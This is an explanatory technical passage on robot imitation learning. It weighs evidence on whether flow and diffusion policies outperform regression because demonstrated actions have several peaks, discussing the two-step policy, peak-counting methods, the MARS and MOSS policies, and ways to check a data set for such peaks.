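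| Training data | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

They conclude that hidden peaks do not explain the full difference, since the flow policy still does better. They call the narrowing slight, but the gap shrank by 60%. Half of that came from the flow policy getting worse, perhaps because it was now copying an imperfect policy. Regression improved by only 0.06, or 30% of the original gap, and some of that gain may come from removing ordinary scatter in human movements rather than separate peaks.

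The remaining gap of 0.08 is also uncertain. For one network design, the paper reports that regression's average success on Tool-Hang was 0.46 in one experiment and 0.64 in another, so a gap of 0.08 could come from differences between training runs.

Another of their experiments, with smaller networks, gives clearer evidence against averaging. They made two more data sets in which the flow policy paused from time to time, and added random noise to the actions in one of them. Pauses create conflicting examples, because the recorded action for the same observation is sometimes to move and sometimes to wait. The mean gap between the best flow and regression checkpoints across the three designs was 0.25 on human data, 0.17 on deterministic data and 0.13 on both data sets with pauses, so adding conflicts did not widen the gap. Averaging could therefore account for at most about 60% of the gap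 on Tool-Hang, and probably much less.

### The two-step policy

A flow policy differs from regression in three ways. It learns a distribution, it receives noise during training, and it builds an action in several steps, each with its own training target. Pan and colleagues built policies that have only some of these features. Their minimal iterative policy keeps the noise and the steps but does not learn a distribution. It trains one network on two tasks, both with squared error:

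1. Predict the recorded action a from the observation alone.
2. Predict a from the observation and a noisy copy, 0.9a + 0.1z, where z is random noise.

To act, the robot uses no noise at all. The network predicts an action, receives 0.9 times that prediction as its second input, and predicts again. This table shows the average success on Tool-Hang with one network design:

| Policy | Noise in training | Runs of the network | Success |
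|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | 1 | 0.46 |
| Regression with a noise input | Yes | 1 | 0.54 |
| Two steps without noise | No | 2 | 0.33 |
| Two-step policy | Yes | 2 | 0.74 |
| Flow | Yes | 9 | 0.66 |

Adding either noise or a second step helps little on its own, but a policy with both performs as well as flow. Removing the intermediate target cut the two-step policy's success over all three designs from 0.80 to 0.42. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a benchmark with language instructions, the two-step policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, flow 81.6% and regression 78.0%.

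The two-step policy can still average. If drivers pass the obstacle at exactly -1 or +1 with equal probability, its first prediction is 0, its second input is 0, and by symmetry its final answer is 0. If 70% pass at +1 instead, the first prediction is 0.4 and the second input is 0.36. By the formula given earlier for the best guess from a noisy copy, the final answer is then almost exactly +1. A real network might not produce this answer, because the noisy copies in training lie close to -0.9 and +0.9 and almost none are near 0.36. Still, success with two squared-error steps doesn't prove that the data have one peak, since the second step can move an average towards a real action.

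Results from training with absolute error also hint that averaging conflicting actions is not the main problem. Absolute error predicts the median, which lies inside the larger of two unequal peaks, so if averaging were the main problem, the gains should be more consistent. Absolute error raised regression's best result on Tool-Hang from 0.50 to 0.76 with one design, but made almost no difference with another (0.73 against 0.71). On the long LIBERO tasks, it lowered success from 78.0% to 62.4%.

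All of Pan and colleagues' policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but after small disturbances, the flow and two-step policies chose actions closer to what experts did in neighbouring situations. This matters because a robot's small errors soon take it to places the demonstrations never covered. Pan and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism that keeps these policies closer to the experts' actions, so they can't fully explain why the two steps work.

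He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) propose instead, in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, that a diffusion policy trained on a small data set essentially memorises a table of actions and looks them up. This fits the exact flow-matching solution described earlier, which returns the one recorded outcome for each input. Neither account requires the data to have several peaks.

### Why two actions seldom meet

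People complete the Kitchen subtasks in different orders, but regression doesn't average them. Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A Kitchen observation contains 30 numbers. Splitting each into a high and a low half gives about a billion combinations, and the data set has only 566 demonstrations. Many of the 30 numbers change together, so far fewer combinations occur in practice, but two people still rarely face the same observation and then act differently.

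A network can then learn to predict each choice from small differences between observations, like the shadow on the road in the car example. Over 1,000 runs in Kitchen, the regression policy completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policy, although it outputs only one action for each observation. The flow policy was also no better at switching sharply between actions. When the researchers slightly disturbed the robot on Push-T, the regression policy's actions changed about twice as much as the flow policy's.

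Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, counted the peaks in the distribution of demonstrated actions. For each of 1,000 observations per data set, they collected similar observations from other demonstrations and fitted a mixture of bell curves to these observations and the actions that followed. From this they calculated the distribution of actions at the original observation and counted its peaks, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, they found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 peaks.

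| Data set | Average peaks, next 10 actions | Average peaks, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The simulated benchmarks average close to one peak per observation, which supports Pan and colleagues. But these averages are taken over whole demonstrations. An average of 1.07 could mean that 7% of observations have two peaks and the rest have one, and a robot that fails at just one of the observations with two peaks fails the task.

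### Where the demonstrations do split

Regression does fail when the distribution of expert actions really has several peaks. In a small example by Pan and colleagues, the expert behaves in two ways at the same state. The regression policy predicts an action between the two, while the flow policy learns both behaviors. They also leave open how common such peaks are in multi-task training, where one policy learns from many people doing many tasks.

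Datres and colleagues trained policies for a real surgical robot to grasp tissue in a model abdomen on either side of a sensitive spot, using 45 demonstrations for each side. The regression policy averaged the two sides and never succeeded. Another policy lost one side during training but still succeeded in 85% of its trials, so losing one option can do much less harm than averaging two.

Jia and colleagues argue that the distribution of possible actions in a task usually has several peaks only at a few decision points. Their MARS policy starts each action from a blend of random noise and the robot's own recent movements, and a small network sets the share of noise. To train that network, they find the 20 examples with the most similar recent movements and measure how much the next actions differ. The policy has to start with at least that much spread, while the other training terms push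 the noise down. The policy also takes more computing steps when it starts with more noise, up to ten.

They tested MARS on eight simulated tasks, four of which could be done in several valid ways, and on four real-robot tasks with demonstrations split evenly between two ways. For example, 100 demonstrations gripped a cup by its rim and 100 by its handle. On the real robots, MARS had an average success rate 16.67 percentage points higher than ordinary flow matching and computed an action in about 5 milliseconds instead of 28. Their deterministic policy, which starts only from recent movements, used only one of the two ways on the real robots and often failed completely on the simulated tasks with several valid ways.

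On simulated cube stacking, which can be done in only one way, the deterministic policy reached 86% after 100 rounds of training, while flow matching reached 58%. MARS reached 98%. Jia and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps even on this task because demonstrations always vary slightly.

Their navigation task, which has four gaps to pass through, also shows the effect of training towards a single prediction. A flow policy used the gaps 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 runs. Adding an absolute-error term on the policy's final action changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4, so more routes went through the two middle gaps.

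In *MOSS*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, let the user choose which way the robot does a task. They label each demonstration by the way it shows and give each way its own region of starting noise. The regions move apart where the demonstrations diverge and merge where they agree. On three real tasks, the robot followed the requested way 84.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a flow policy that received the label as an extra input. In simulation, when only 10 of 100 demonstrations showed the rarer way, the robot followed it on request more than 90% of the time.

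None of this contradicts Pan and colleagues' benchmark results. Jia and colleagues cite that paper, mostly on the drawbacks of training with noise, and do not dispute its findings. Most of the MARS and MOSS tasks that can be done in several ways use demonstrations that the researchers deliberately split between those ways. They therefore show what happens when demonstrations take different approaches, but not how often this occurs in ordinary data.

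### How to check a data set for peaks

Measuring spread is the easiest check, but it can mislead. In the car example with drivers at exactly -1 or +1, two randomly chosen drivers differ by 1 on average. A single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.89 gives the same average difference. The nearest-neighbour measure in MARS therefore shows where actions vary but can't show whether they form separate groups.

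Ma and colleagues instead measure the share of the variance in actions that lies between labelled ways of doing the task, rather than within them. For the car with its usual peaks of width 0.1, the variance between sides is 1 and the variance within each side is 0.01, so with equal weights the share is 99%. The share is close to zero if the labels are unrelated to the actions. On their robot tasks, the estimated share peaks where the ways diverge and falls once the robot has committed to one. The drawback is that someone has to know the ways in advance and label them.

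Without labels, the peak count by Datres and colleagues is a better choice. It should cover as many future actions as the policy predicts, because the two sides in tissue grasping were much clearer over 30 actions than over 10. The counts should also be checked for each observation, especially at the start of a task and before any obstacle, because an average over the data set hides the rare observations with several peaks.

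A training experiment can then show whether the peaks matter. In *Conditional Trajectory Peaks*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the same network to make one guess and to make four, where each guess is a whole sequence of actions with its own probability. On Push-T, the score rose only from 77.3% to 80.3%. On a task where the robot has to align an object from the inside or the outside, success rose from 69.2% to 79.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.3 to 21.1 percentage points. The second result suggests that the peaks matter, but the interval barely excludes zero.

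Allowing more guesses can also fail because a robot carries out only the first few actions of each sequence before predicting again, so it may start towards the left and then switch to the right. When Wu and colleagues made the policy favour guesses that continue its previous choice, the Push-T score rose from 85.7% to 91.4% with the same trained network. A policy that switches between two good routes can look as if it is averaging them, and comparing its individual predictions with the path the robot took can help tell the two problems apart.
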